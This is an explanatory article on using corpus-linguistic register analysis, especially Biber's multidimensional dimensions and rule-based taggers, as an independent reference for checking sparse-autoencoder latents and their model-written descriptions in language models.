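# Using register analysis from corpus linguistics to check features learned by language models

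## What registers are, and what it means to check a learned feature

Register analysis is the branch of linguistics that studies how language changes with the situation. Someone telling a friend about a bad night's sleep and someone writing a journal article on insomnia may both use standard English, but they choose different words and grammar, regularly enough that linguists can count the differences. Interpretability research, a branch of machine learning, looks for meaningful parts inside trained language models. It has produced millions of internal units with short English labels, such as "plural nouns" or "formal writing", and a second language model wrote most of the labels. Linguists had ways of measuring plural nouns and formal writing long before either model existed, so their measures provide an independent check on the labels.

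### Register, dialect and style

Biber and Conrad, in *Register, Genre, and Style*, define a register as a variety of language associated with a particular situation of use, including people's purposes in that situation. To describe a register, an analyst must describe the situation, find the linguistic features that occur often across many texts from it, and explain why the situation favours those features. A linguistic feature is anything countable in grammar or vocabulary, such as past-tense verbs or contractions. For example, people in face-to-face conversation share a time and place, answer each other and mostly talk about their own lives, which is why *I*, *you* and questions are common.

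Here are two invented passages on coffee and sleep, each 26 words long. The first is conversation:

> I had a coffee at six and then I couldn't sleep. Do you still drink it that late? I don't, not any more. You'd hate it.

The second is academic prose:

> Consumption of caffeine in the early evening was followed by a delay in sleep onset. A reduction in evening intake is recommended for adults with insomnia.

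The conversation has three uses of *I*, two of *you*, three contractions and a question. The academic passage has none of these. It has two passives (*was followed*, *is recommended*) and nominalizations (nouns made from verbs), such as *consumption* and *reduction*. These forms allow the passage to discuss drinking coffee without mentioning anyone who drinks it. According to *Register Variation Remains Stable Across 60 Languages* (2022), they suit scientific writing because they remove the person who acts from the sentence.

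*The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* (Grieve, Bartl and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a dialect, defined by the social background of the people communicating, from a register, defined by the context in which they communicate. A doctor from Glasgow could produce both passages above, and traces of Scottish English might appear in either. Biber and Conrad reserve "style" for habits that come from taste rather than function, such as the preferences of one novelist or one century. They use "genre" for the conventional structure of a complete text, such as the way a letter opens and closes. A genre marker may occur just once in a text, while register features occur throughout, so an excerpt is enough for register analysis.

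Grieve and colleagues treat a variety of language as a population of texts, spoken or written, and a corpus as a sample from that population. They remark that a handful of conversations and emails from Great Britain does represent British English, "just not very well". The same problem affects any test of a model against a corpus, because the result is limited to the kinds of text in the sample.

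### Tokens, activations and probes

Language models work on tokens, which are often whole words and often pieces of words. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) includes example sentences for GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, in which "magenta" is two tokens and "doorknob" is three. Linguists count words, so researchers have to match tokens to words before comparing a model's features with linguists' counts.

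At each layer, the model computes an activation for every token, which is a vector $\mathbf{x}$ of hundreds or thousands of numbers. In GPT-style models, the activation depends on the token and everything before it, so the activation for a common word like *the* can carry information about the kind of text the word appears in.

A probe is the simplest tool for finding such information. A researcher takes texts with known labels, say academic and non-academic, and fits a small classifier to the activations. In the linear case it computes

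$$f(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b$$

and predicts "academic" when the result is above zero. The weights $\mathbf{w}$ pick out a direction in the space of activations. The category came from the researcher, and the probe only looks for it.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without labels. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few active units out of a very large set, and each of these units is a latent. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of that year, in the following form. The encoder computes how strongly latent $i$ fires:

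$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{x} + c_i)$$

This is a linear probe, with weights $\mathbf{e}_i$ and a constant $c_i$, plus one addition: ReLU turns every negative result into zero, so a latent is either off or on to some positive degree. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the latents that are on:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{d}_0 + z_1\mathbf{d}_1 + z_2\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + z_m\mathbf{d}_m$$

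Each of the $m$ latents has its own direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, and the decoder adds up these directions in proportion to how strongly the latents fire, starting from a constant vector $\mathbf{d}_0$. Training adjusts all the weights to make this loss small on average over many tokens:

$$\text{loss} = \|\hat{\mathbf{x}}-\mathbf{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,\big(z_1\|\mathbf{d}_1\| + \dots + z_m\|\mathbf{d}_m\|\big)$$

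The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity of the latents and is weighted by $\lambda$. The penalty includes the length of each decoder direction because otherwise training could shrink every $z_i$ and lengthen the directions to match, reducing the penalty without making anything sparser. Later designs often change the sparsity rule. TopK, a common one, keeps a fixed number of latents for each input.

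The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 fired on each token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. A probe on the raw activations might still find a register signal in the variance that the reconstruction missed, which was up to 35% of the total.

The loss used to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has no term for tense, formality or any other category. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, points out that the objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and that whether the SAE has recovered some specified structure is a separate matter. Training produces a set of numbered latents with no names.

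### How latents get their descriptions

Naming latents by hand is slow. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *DECODE* that a typical SAE has between 16,384 and 262,144 latents, and that studies with manual inspection usually cover around a hundred. So researchers use another language model to name them. The method goes back to OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a 2023 project in which GPT-4 wrote and scored descriptions for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, and most of the descriptions scored poorly.

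*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) carried the procedure over to latents. The researchers recorded a latent's activation on each token of 50,000 text fragments, 64 tokens apiece, and kept the 20 fragments with the highest peaks. GPT-4 received five of these, with the activations marked, and proposed a description. GPT-3.5 then received the description and ten other fragments, five that activated the latent strongly and five random ones, and had to guess the activation on every token. The score is the correlation between the guesses $\hat{a}$ and the true activations $a$ over all tokens:

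$$r = \frac{\sum (a-\bar a)(\hat a-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum (a-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum(\hat a-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

This method, called simulation scoring, is expensive. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced cheaper tests that treat the description as a yes-or-no classifier. In detection, the scoring model receives a passage and predicts whether the latent fires anywhere in it. In fuzzing, it receives a passage with some tokens marked and predicts whether the latent fires on those tokens. Writing descriptions for a million latents this way would cost about $200.

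The description depends heavily on which examples are used. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written only from the strongest activations were specific but fitted the weaker activations badly, while sampling across the whole range sometimes gave descriptions too broad to mean much. Their passages were 32 tokens long, and they expected the method to do badly on latents that stay active over longer stretches. This is a problem for register, which depends on how often grammatical forms occur across a text, because a 32-token passage will often contain no passives, even in a chemistry paper.

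Practice has since become more careful. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses separate articles for writing and testing descriptions, and takes examples from every quarter of the activation range. It also adds harder negatives, which are passages where the latent does not fire but a similar one does. Qwen and Mistral each test the descriptions the other wrote.

### Where the circle lies

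This is only partly circular. The activations are measurements, so a description that predicts them on fresh text has passed a real test. In the study by Paulo and colleagues, fuzzing scores also agreed somewhat with human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69 across 81 descriptions.

A description can score well even if it uses a word like "formal" differently from a linguist. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports a latent in Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model, for "conversational and narrative fragments" and another for structures in "formal or factual writing". To score such a description, a model classifies passages as formal or not. If the model that wrote the description has the same unusual idea of what counts as formal, the two will agree and the score will be high, even though a linguist might call half of the passages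 something else. Replacing Qwen with Mistral helps only to the extent that their unusual classifications differ. Kim and colleagues call the process "self-referential" and trace the problem to the lack of any ground truth for what a latent means. Their remedy is to look for agreement among several models and have people inspect selected cases, but they concede that the models may agree because they share biases.

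High scores can also come from something other than a good description. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) reanalysed stored fuzzing tests on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents. Because of how the code built the tests, the wrong passages had 3.6 marked tokens on average and the right ones 1.9. A rule that ignored the description and only counted marks reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, against 0.838 for the language models doing the scoring. That rule used information about how many marks the wrong passages had. A rule without this information still reached 0.902, against 0.844 for the language models, on 500 held-out latents, though the comparison was inconclusive on a small set from another model. These results weaken the absolute level of a score as evidence that a description is good, which is how readers usually treat it. Chen does not show that the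 scoring models exploit the marks, or that published rankings of latents are wrong. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that SAEs trained on models with random weights often got similar scores to SAEs trained on trained models.

A description of a neuron can score well and still be inaccurate. Huang and colleagues tested 300 of GPT-4's neuron descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. Of the test strings that fitted a description, 64% activated the neuron; of the strings that activated the neuron, 50% fitted the description. The original scores did not predict which descriptions would do better. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The description is scored on ten passages, five chosen because the neuron fired strongly on them and five chosen at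 random. Only a random passage containing "2001" could expose the error. If one passage in a thousand contains it, the chance of catching the error is $1-0.999^5$, about half a percent. Current practice uses more negative passages and harder ones, which makes such errors easier to catch, but someone still has to know which negatives to look for.

An outside reference can show which texts a latent should fire on. Earlier work at Anthropic studied latents for things like Arabic script, which can be identified from a list of characters. *Scaling Monosemanticity* moved to more abstract latents, for which no such list existed, and used Claude 3 Opus to rate how well each passage fitted the description. It also reported difficulty measuring sensitivity, which is how reliably a latent fires on the text it supposedly stands for. Register measures fall usefully between these two cases. The rate of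 nominalizations is much more abstract than a character set, but a program can compute it for any text, including texts on which the latent doesn't fire.

### Four claims a check might support

A researcher who compares a category such as academic prose with a model's activations might make any of four claims, and evidence for one does not support the next. Lamsiyah and colleagues draw a similar distinction, but they use "recoverability" for what an SAE recovers, whereas the first claim below concerns the activations themselves.

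The weakest claim is that information distinguishing academic prose from other texts can be recovered from the model's activations. A probe supports this claim if it predicts the labels of texts it was not trained on better than a sensible baseline does. Accuracy alone can mislead, because the probe may have learned to detect topic instead of register. Even a probe that does detect register doesn't show whether any single latent carries the distinction.

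That one latent tracks one category is a much stronger claim. Let $A$ be the set of academic passages and $F$ the set of passages on which the latent fires. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, compute

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|A\cap F|}{|F|},\qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|A\cap F|}{|A|},\qquad F_1 = \frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

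Say a test set holds 200 academic passages among 1,000, and the latent fires on 150 passages, of which 120 are academic. Precision is 0.80, recall is 0.60 and $F_1$ is about 0.69. Both halves matter. If ten latents each covered a different tenth of academic prose, each could have perfect precision and a recall of only 0.10, and the one-latent claim would fail while the first claim held. (Readers should check which way round a paper defines these terms. Huang and colleagues ask how well the description predicts the neuron, so their precision is what Makelov and colleagues call recall. $F_1$ is the same either way.)

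A third claim, that the description is accurate, can be false even when a latent tracks academic prose very well. For example, the label might be "citations" when the latent also fires on academic passages that have none. To test the wording, a researcher needs unseen passages that fit the description and near misses that do not. A description that passes this test may still fit other latents. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 latents with labels written by people and found only 235 different labels. "Plural nouns" alone covered 101 latents. A reader given a label would still have to choose among about seven candidates on average. Some of the annotators' notes on the "plural nouns" latents mention "scientific contexts" and "algebra contexts", which suggests that register may help distinguish latents that share a grammatical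 label.

The last claim is that the model uses the feature. Correlation cannot establish this, because an activation can contain information that doesn't affect anything downstream. The evidence has to come from changing the latent, running the model and checking whether the output changes as predicted. For register, that could mean strengthening the latent and counting nominalizations in what the model then writes. In the neuron study, Huang and colleagues swapped a neuron's value between two inputs, such as two prompts asking for the year after a given year, and found no evidence that the neurons carried the concepts in their descriptions.

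A successful intervention shows what the edit does, but it may not show how the model normally works. Lamsiyah and colleagues give a toy example with three numbers inside a model, whose output is the sum of the second and third. Input A gives $(2,0,1)$ and input B gives $(0,0,0)$, so the outputs are 1 and 0, and the whole difference comes from the third number. Copying A's component along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ into B gives $(1,1,0)$, which changes B's output to 1, the same as A's. But the edit leaves the third number unchanged. It moves a signal from the first number, which the output ignores, into the second, which is normally inactive. A claim about how the model normally works therefore also needs tests of the route the signal takes.

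### What makes a reference independent

All four claims depend on the reference, and a reference that shares its origins with the learned feature will match it too easily. Three conditions guard against this. People should have defined the category before the model existed, so that nobody could shape it to fit what the model turned out to contain. They should have done so without a model's help, because otherwise the circularity described above returns at an earlier step. And they should have used criteria other than the feature's activations, because a category derived from the passages that most strongly activate a latent will fit that latent by construction.

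Biber's linguistic features meet all three conditions. *Syntactic Patterns and Stylistic Functions in Narrative Prose* (2026) reports that in 1988 Douglas Biber applied factor analysis to 67 of these features across 23 spoken and written genres and found that they group into a few dimensions of variation. Most other standards for checking features in the interpretability literature meet fewer conditions.

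| Reference | Defined before the model? | Without a model's help? | Without the activations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biber's linguistic features | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prompt attributes, such as which name is the indirect object (Makelov and colleagues) | No | Yes | Partly: earlier work on the same model's internals guided the choice |
| Test sentences for neurons (Huang and colleagues) | No | No: GPT-3.5 helped build them, and people checked them | Partly: one of the two sets starts from text that activated the neuron |
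| Labels written by people (McCann) | No | Yes | No |
| Scores from a judge model | No | No | No |

A reference that fails one condition can still be useful. The labels in McCann's data are good descriptions because people wrote them carefully with full access to the activations, but that access also makes them a poor test of other descriptions. Partly meeting a condition helps too. *From Input to Output* (2026) withheld the judge model's scores from the human raters, which made the ratings independent of the judge, although models still wrote the explanations under review.

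Independence also does not make a category relevant. Makelov and colleagues warn that concepts meaningful to people may not match the model's own computations, and this could be true of a category defined in 1988 too.

In practice, the second condition is the easiest to break without noticing. Biber's definitions are old, but the tagger that applies them to a new text, by marking each word's grammatical category, is often a recently trained neural network. That is acceptable if its users have compared its output with text that people annotated by hand, as in corpora like GUM. If they have instead asked a large language model to do the tagging, they are again using one model to check another, however old the definitions are.

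## Measuring register with multidimensional analysis

Multidimensional analysis describes a text with a few scores, each placing it on a scale such as narrative to non-narrative. Biber set out the method in *Variation across Speech and Writing* (1988), and it has become a standard in corpus linguistics. The scores are calculated from counts of common grammatical features, so a researcher who compares a score with a latent can trace the score back to particular words. The scores also depend on the tagger, the collection of texts and several statistical choices.

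### From texts to factors

Biber took 15 of his 23 registers from the Lancaster-Oslo-Bergen corpus and six from the London-Lund corpus, both collections of British English. The first 15 are written registers, from press reports to romantic fiction, and the other six are spoken. He added personal and professional letters, then ran a tagger and counted the 67 linguistic features in each text. *Variation in Language and Cohesion across Written and Spoken Registers* (Louwerse, McCarthy and colleagues, 2004) sorts these features into 15 groups, including tense and aspect, pronouns, questions, passives, subordination and modal verbs. Most counts become rates per 1,000 words. Two exceptions are average word length and the type/token ratio, which measures how varied the vocabulary is.

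The rates are on very different scales. Nouns can occur a few hundred times per 1,000 words, while split infinitives hardly occur at all. Biber therefore standardized them. If $x_{jt}$ is the rate of feature $j$ in text $t$, and $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of that rate over the whole corpus, then

$$z_{jt} = \frac{x_{jt}-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

A value of 2 means that the text uses the feature two standard deviations more than the average text.

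Factor analysis then looks at how the features correlate. With 67 features there are 2,211 pairs, and many of them move together. For example, texts with many past-tense verbs tend to have many third-person pronouns, because both are useful for telling stories. The analysis explains these correlations with a small number $m$ of unobserved factors:

$$z_{jt} = \lambda_{j1}F_{1t} + \lambda_{j2}F_{2t} + \dots + \lambda_{jm}F_{mt} + \varepsilon_{jt}$$

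Here $F_{1t}$ is the position of text $t$ on the first factor. The loading $\lambda_{j1}$ is how strongly that factor affects feature $j$, and $\varepsilon_{jt}$ is whatever the factors leave unexplained. (The decoder of an SAE also adds up weighted directions.) If the factors are uncorrelated, the model predicts a correlation between features $j$ and $k$ of

$$r_{jk} = \lambda_{j1}\lambda_{k1} + \dots + \lambda_{jm}\lambda_{km}$$

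Two features with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 on a single factor should correlate at 0.56, the product of their loadings. The software estimates the loadings that best reproduce all the observed correlations.

Many sets of loadings reproduce the correlations between features equally well. Suppose one feature has loadings of 0.6 and 0.6 on two factors, and another has 0.6 and −0.6. Turning the axes by 45 degrees can change the loadings to (0, 0.85) and (0.85, 0). The predicted correlation between the two features is still zero, but each feature now loads on only one factor. Analysts use this step, called rotation, to make the factors easier to interpret. Biber used a version called promax, which also allows the factors to correlate.

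Biber then ignored loadings between −0.35 and 0.35 and interpreted the rest. In the chapter on interpretation, *Textual dimensions in speech and writing* (1988), he assumes that linguistic features occur together because they serve the same communicative functions. A factor with a functional interpretation is a dimension.

### The six dimensions

Louwerse and colleagues list the dimensions that Biber found. In plain words, they are:

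1. Involved language, which is personal and interactive, versus informational language
2. Storytelling versus other purposes
3. Explicit reference versus reference that depends on the situation
4. Open persuasion
5. Abstract content versus content that is not abstract
6. Adding information while speaking in real time

*Exploring Fictional Styles along Universal Dimensions of Register Variation* (Biber and Egbert, 2024) gives the main linguistic features of the first two dimensions. Attributive adjectives are adjectives placed before a noun, as in *early evening*.

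| Dimension | Frequent in high-scoring texts | Frequent in low-scoring texts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mental verbs such as *think*, omitted *that*, contractions, present-tense verbs, first- and second-person pronouns, *it*, WH-questions, hedges, emphatics | Nouns, long words, prepositions, varied vocabulary, attributive adjectives |
| 2 | Past-tense verbs, third-person pronouns, perfect aspect, communication verbs such as *say* | Present-tense verbs, attributive adjectives |

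On Dimension 1, face-to-face conversation averages about 35, while academic prose and press reports average about −15. Register accounts for 84% of the variance in these scores, which is a strong reason to use them as a reference. But none of the six dimensions separates all speech from all writing. On Dimension 1, personal letters average about 20, higher than interviews, and broadcasts fall below zero.

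Biber and Egbert see Dimension 1 as influenced by both what the speaker or writer wants to do and how much time there is to plan and edit. Personal letters score high even though their writers can take their time, which suggests that purpose matters a great deal. A latent that follows Dimension 1 might reflect either influence.

### A dimension score worked by hand

To score a text on dimension $d$, Biber adds the standardized values of the features with positive loadings, $P_d$, and subtracts those of the features with negative loadings, $N_d$:

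$$D_d(t) = \sum_{j\in P_d} z_{jt} - \sum_{j\in N_d} z_{jt}$$

The loadings decide which features go into the sum, but they don't weight it, so a feature with a loading of 0.4 counts as much as one with 0.9. Each feature also counts on only one dimension. Present-tense verbs and attributive adjectives are already part of Dimension 1, so Biber leaves them out of the Dimension 2 score. That leaves few enough features to count by hand. Here is an invented story of exactly 100 words:

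> Maria had given up coffee in the spring, and for a month she slept well. Then her brother came to stay. He had brought a bag of beans from Lisbon, and he told her that one cup after dinner never hurt anybody. She drank it. At three in the morning she was still awake. Her brother slept until ten. When he came down to the kitchen, he said that the beans were good for the heart. Maria made a pot of tea and put the bag in the bin. There is still a smell of coffee in the hall today.

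The means and standard deviations below are also invented. The real mean counts for each genre are in an appendix to Biber's 1988 book.

| Linguistic feature | Count | Per 1,000 words | Mean | Standard deviation | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past-tense verbs | 12 | 120 | 40 | 32 | 2.5 |
| Third-person pronouns | 10 | 100 | 30 | 25 | 2.8 |
| Perfect aspect | 2 | 20 | 9 | 5 | 2.2 |
| Communication verbs | 2 | 20 | 8 | 5 | 2.4 |

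The score is 2.5 + 2.8 + 2.2 + 2.4 = 9.9, so the story is strongly narrative. The academic passage about caffeine in the previous section scores −4.6 with the same values, because it has one past-tense verb (*was*) in 26 words and none of the other three features. A text with none of the four features would get the lowest possible score, −5.9, but high scores have no comparable limit.

In this example, a tagger has to label *hurt* and *put* as past tense, although they look the same in the present. It also needs a rule for whether the *had* in *had given* counts as past tense as well as perfect aspect. In the table, it counts only as perfect. Counting it as both would raise the score to 10.5.

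A bigger problem is that a single word can change a short text's score a lot. One more perfect verb in the story would raise the rate by 10 per 1,000 words and the score by 2 points. It would add only 0.2 points in a 1,000-word text, but more than 6 in a 32-word passage. Automated descriptions of latents often rely on passages of about that length, so a dimension score for a single passage would be mostly noise.

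### Errors in tagging

Outside researchers cannot get Biber's tagger, but his 1988 book lists its algorithms. Nini used these to build the Multidimensional Analysis Tagger (MAT), a free program that also places texts on the 1988 dimensions. Le Foll and Shakir write in *The Multi-Feature Tagger of English (MFTE)* that MAT reproduces the original with only very minor differences. Biber's tagger has changed a lot since 1988, so outsiders can't reproduce newer studies that use it.

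Le Foll and Shakir wrote an open tagger, the MFTE, and gave it an unusually thorough test. Annotators checked 61,154 tags in 60 British and American texts, including academic articles, fiction, conversations and text messages. They found that 97.1% of the tags were correct, leaving out punctuation and other tags that the program doesn't count. But 12 of the 74 linguistic features missed the target of 90% for precision, recall or both. The six least accurate were stranded prepositions (*the chair I sat on*), imperatives, omitted *that*, WH-questions, non-finite past participles and passives with *get*. Three of these (stranded prepositions, omitted *that* and WH-questions) help define the involved end of Dimension 1.

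The MFTE also made more errors in speech (3.4% of tags) than in academic writing (2.2%). Le Foll and Shakir doubt that this matters for most purposes. It may matter more for checking a latent, because an error that occurs mainly in conversation shifts the scores of all conversations in the same direction. For instance, taggers often mistake *um* and *er* for nouns. Nouns lower the Dimension 1 score, so each hesitation would make a conversation look slightly more like academic prose. The MFTE avoids this by counting such sounds separately.

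Recent versions of Biber's tagger handle difficult words in speech by using different rules and probabilities for different registers. Le Foll and Shakir decided against this because it might build the expected pattern into the counts. An independent check should avoid it for the same reason. If the tagger applies different rules to texts labelled as conversation, some of the measured difference between conversation and academic prose may come from the label.

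Taggers also define features differently. MAT counts *on the other hand* as a single linking expression, while the MFTE also counts its preposition, determiner, adjective and noun. Le Foll and Shakir cite a comparison of three taggers by Picoral, Staples and Reppen, in which differences on just four features were large enough to change the conclusions. Counts from one tagger should therefore never go into the formula with another tagger's means. Checking some tags by hand in every register of the test set is also worthwhile, particularly for the features most important to the claim.

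### Neurobiber and the rule-based taggers

In *Neurobiber*, Alkiek, Zhu and colleagues (2025) present two newer taggers for 96 linguistic features, including Biber's 67. BiberPlus analyses each sentence with a standard parser and applies hand-written rules. Neurobiber is a version of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, trained on about 32 million 100-token chunks of text to reproduce BiberPlus's output.

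| Tagger | Linguistic features | Method | Output | Published test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAT | 67 | Stanford tagger, then rules | Counts and 1988 dimension scores | Comparison with Biber's 1988 tagger |
| MFTE | 74, plus over 70 optional | Stanza tagger, then rules | Counts | Human review of 60 texts (for the 74) |
| BiberPlus | 96 | spaCy parser, then rules | Counts, or presence and absence | 225 small programmed tests |
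| Neurobiber | 96 | Fine-tuned language model | Presence and absence | Agreement with BiberPlus |

Neurobiber's advantage is speed. It processes about 117,000 tokens per second, 56 times as many as MAT, though MAT ran on a single processor and Neurobiber on a graphics card. Alkiek and colleagues estimate that Neurobiber could tag the 1.1 trillion tokens of Common Crawl, a collection of web pages, in 13.6 days on eight graphics cards. MAT would need over two years with eight parallel processes.

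Neurobiber's average $F_1$ is 0.97, but this measures agreement with BiberPlus rather than with people. If a rule in BiberPlus mistakes some subordinate clauses for questions, Neurobiber will learn the same mistake, and it will count as correct. The data were also split by chunk, so parts of one text could appear in both the training and test sets.

The output is a problem for register work too. Neurobiber predicts whether a feature occurs in a chunk, and register depends on how often. If a feature occurs $r$ times per 1,000 tokens and the occurrences are spread at random, the chance of finding at least one in a 100-token chunk is

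$$p = 1 - e^{-r/10}$$

At 20 per 1,000 this is 86%, and at 40 it is 98%, so doubling the rate adds only 12 percentage points. Nouns and prepositions, two of the main features at the informational end of Dimension 1, are so common that almost every chunk contains some. Still, when Alkiek and colleagues ran a principal component analysis on Neurobiber's output for a corpus of web registers, the second component resembled Dimension 1. The first component combined narrative with personal opinion, which Biber's analysis separates. Alkiek and colleagues recommend BiberPlus for anyone who needs exact counts.

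Using Neurobiber as a reference means checking one language model with another. Neurobiber reads the whole chunk, so it could learn to predict passives in anything that looks like a chemistry paper, even if the chunk contains no passives. A latent could respond to the same cues, and the two would then agree even though the latent doesn't detect passives. The rule-based taggers also use trained software for the first step, so they aren't completely free of this problem, but they tag individual words, and a person can look up the words behind every count. Neurobiber doesn't mark where in the chunk the passive is, so it can't help test whether a latent fires on passives. It is better suited to searching a very large corpus for promising texts, where a rule-based tagger can then count the features properly.

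### What depends on the researcher's choices

Linguists have argued over the method for decades. Greg Watson criticised it in 1994, and Biber replied the next year with an article on the role of computational, statistical and interpretive techniques in the analysis. The outcome depends most on the choice of texts, linguistic features, number of factors and rotation.

The choice of texts changes what the dimensions contain. Biber and Egbert compare two analyses of novels. The first used 185 novels from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, and the second added 100 texts by ten famous nineteenth-century authors. Both analyses found an oral–literate dimension and a narrative one. But first- and second-person pronouns, present-tense verbs and communication verbs belonged to the oral–literate dimension in the first analysis and to the narrative one in the second. In novels, most of these features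 come from dialogue, which is both speech-like and non-narrative, so they could reasonably belong to either dimension. Biber's 23 registers include no web pages or emails, which limits their use for work on language models.

Changing the features can change the dimensions even more. Louwerse and colleagues reused Biber's corpora, apart from the letters, but measured 236 features, many of them links between sentences, such as repeated nouns and causal connectives. Their first dimension separated speech from writing almost completely, which none of Biber's dimensions does. They also replaced factor analysis with principal component analysis, so the new features may not explain the whole difference.

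In *SIGIL Unit 07*, a 2023 tutorial, Evert calls the number of factors a "magic" parameter because the researcher has to supply it. Evert also describes rotation as a heuristic. Accounts of Biber's English analysis give different numbers of factors. Louwerse and colleagues list six dimensions, Kilgarriff (1995) counts seven in a review of Biber's next book, and Evert uses five and attributes the choice to Biber.

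Evert applied the method to 923 long written texts from the British National Corpus, using 65 of the 67 features (one of the two missing was the omission of *that*). The five factors explained 55% of the variance. The fifth explained only 2.5%, compared with 1.5% for an average single feature. Six features, including *because* and split infinitives, had no loading above the 0.35 cut-off on any factor. A latent that tracks *because* perfectly might therefore match none of the dimensions, and the researcher would have to compare it with the rate of *because* itself.

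A researcher who reruns the factor analysis on their own corpus could try several numbers of factors and several rotations, then report the version that best matches a latent. Using the 1988 dimensions unchanged prevents this. If those don't suit the texts, the researcher should settle on new dimensions before looking at any activations. The direction of a dimension is also arbitrary. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, put situation-dependent reference at the positive end of Dimension 3, reversing the order in Biber's label. A negative correlation might mean only that the scale runs in opposite directions in two programs.

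A text's score also depends on which part of it the researcher measures. Milička and colleagues cut texts from a corpus of contemporary British English after the first 500 words and scored both parts. On average, the second part scored 1.5 points lower on Dimension 1. That difference is tiny compared with the 50 points between conversation and academic prose, but general fiction and professional letters are only a few points apart. Comparisons between registers with similar scores should therefore use the same part of every text.

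### The geometric alternative

Stephanie Evert and Stella Neumann use a related method called geometric multivariate analysis. It starts from the distances between texts instead of the correlations between features. The distance between texts $s$ and $t$ is

$$d(s,t) = \sqrt{\sum_j (z_{js}-z_{jt})^2}$$

With 65 features, each text is a point in 65 dimensions. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the points are most spread out, then the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first, and so on. The researcher doesn't have to choose the number of factors beforehand, and the data determine the rotation. The researcher then plots the texts and looks for structure before interpreting any direction.

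QuanTOR (2025), a project on the geometric method, accepts that factor analysis finds major dimensions well but argues that it misses finer patterns, such as the difference between translated and original texts. The geometric method can reveal such patterns by adding a small amount of information from known labels. This makes it more sensitive but also a little more like a probe, because the direction is chosen partly using labels. The direction still does not depend on the language model's activations, so it can serve as an independent reference if the researcher tests it on texts that were not used to choose it.

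Geometric analysis still leaves the researcher some arbitrary choices, including which features to use and how to scale them. Evert took logarithms of the standardized values to limit the effect of extreme texts, but concedes that this step has no mathematical justification. On the 923 British texts, the plots from the two methods looked much the same.

In both plots, fiction stood apart from most other texts, but there were few other clear groups. Evert concludes that text type explains only a small part of the variation in Biber's features. This is compatible with the 84% for Dimension 1, because that figure covers a single dimension across speech and writing, while Evert analyzed all the features together and only in written texts. A latent can therefore track one of Biber's features without tracking register.

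Some of the remaining variation comes from dialect. Neumann and Evert applied the geometric method to 41 features in English from Hong Kong, Jamaica and New Zealand, and found that texts of the same register differed between places. *How stable are multivariate findings about register variation across varieties of English* (2025) extends the analysis to nine varieties to test how general the findings are.

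### Other languages

Biber and Egbert report that nearly every multidimensional study has found two of Biber's dimensions: an oral–literate dimension, usually as the first factor, and a narrative dimension. The languages studied include Spanish, Korean, Somali and Czech. The oral–literate dimension appears even in corpora that contain only speech or only writing, so it is not just a by-product of mixing speech and writing.

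The details vary much more. A Czech analysis by Cvrček and colleagues, which Milička and colleagues use, measured 137 linguistic features and produced eight dimensions:

| Czech dimension | Positive end | Negative end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dynamic | Static |
| 2 | Spontaneous | Prepared |
| 3 | More cohesive | Less cohesive |
| 4 | Several themes | One theme |
| 5 | More marking of the addressee | Less marking of the addressee |
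| 6 | General | Particular |
| 7 | Looking ahead | Looking back |
| 8 | Expressing attitudes | Factual |

Judging by the labels, the Czech model has separate dimensions for spontaneity and addressing the listener, while in English both raise the score on Dimension 1. The difference may come from the languages themselves, or from the Czech study's larger set of features and different corpus.

*Register Variation Remains Stable Across 60 Languages* covers far more languages with a simpler method. Li, Dunn and Nini compared tweets with Wikipedia articles by ranking the most common sequences of words or characters by their frequency in each sample. They chose the sequences from other material, such as film subtitles and Bible translations, so that neither the tweets nor the articles could influence the choice. They took the tweets for each language from a single country to keep dialect differences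 out of the comparison. They conclude that register variation is universal.

This supports the idea that situations shape language everywhere, but it doesn't test Biber's dimensions. Frequent character sequences don't identify passives or perfect verbs, and Li, Dunn and Nini expect the groups of features that vary together to differ between languages. A researcher would therefore need to check a multilingual model's latent described as "formal writing" against a separate reference in each language, because a score of 5 from the Czech model doesn't measure the same thing as a score of 5 from the English one.

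## Choosing an annotated corpus as the reference

A dimension score can show that a text is strongly narrative, but not whether it is a short story or a report of a football match. Somebody has to read the text and label it as one or the other. Linguists have labelled several large collections in different ways, and each suits different claims about a learned feature.

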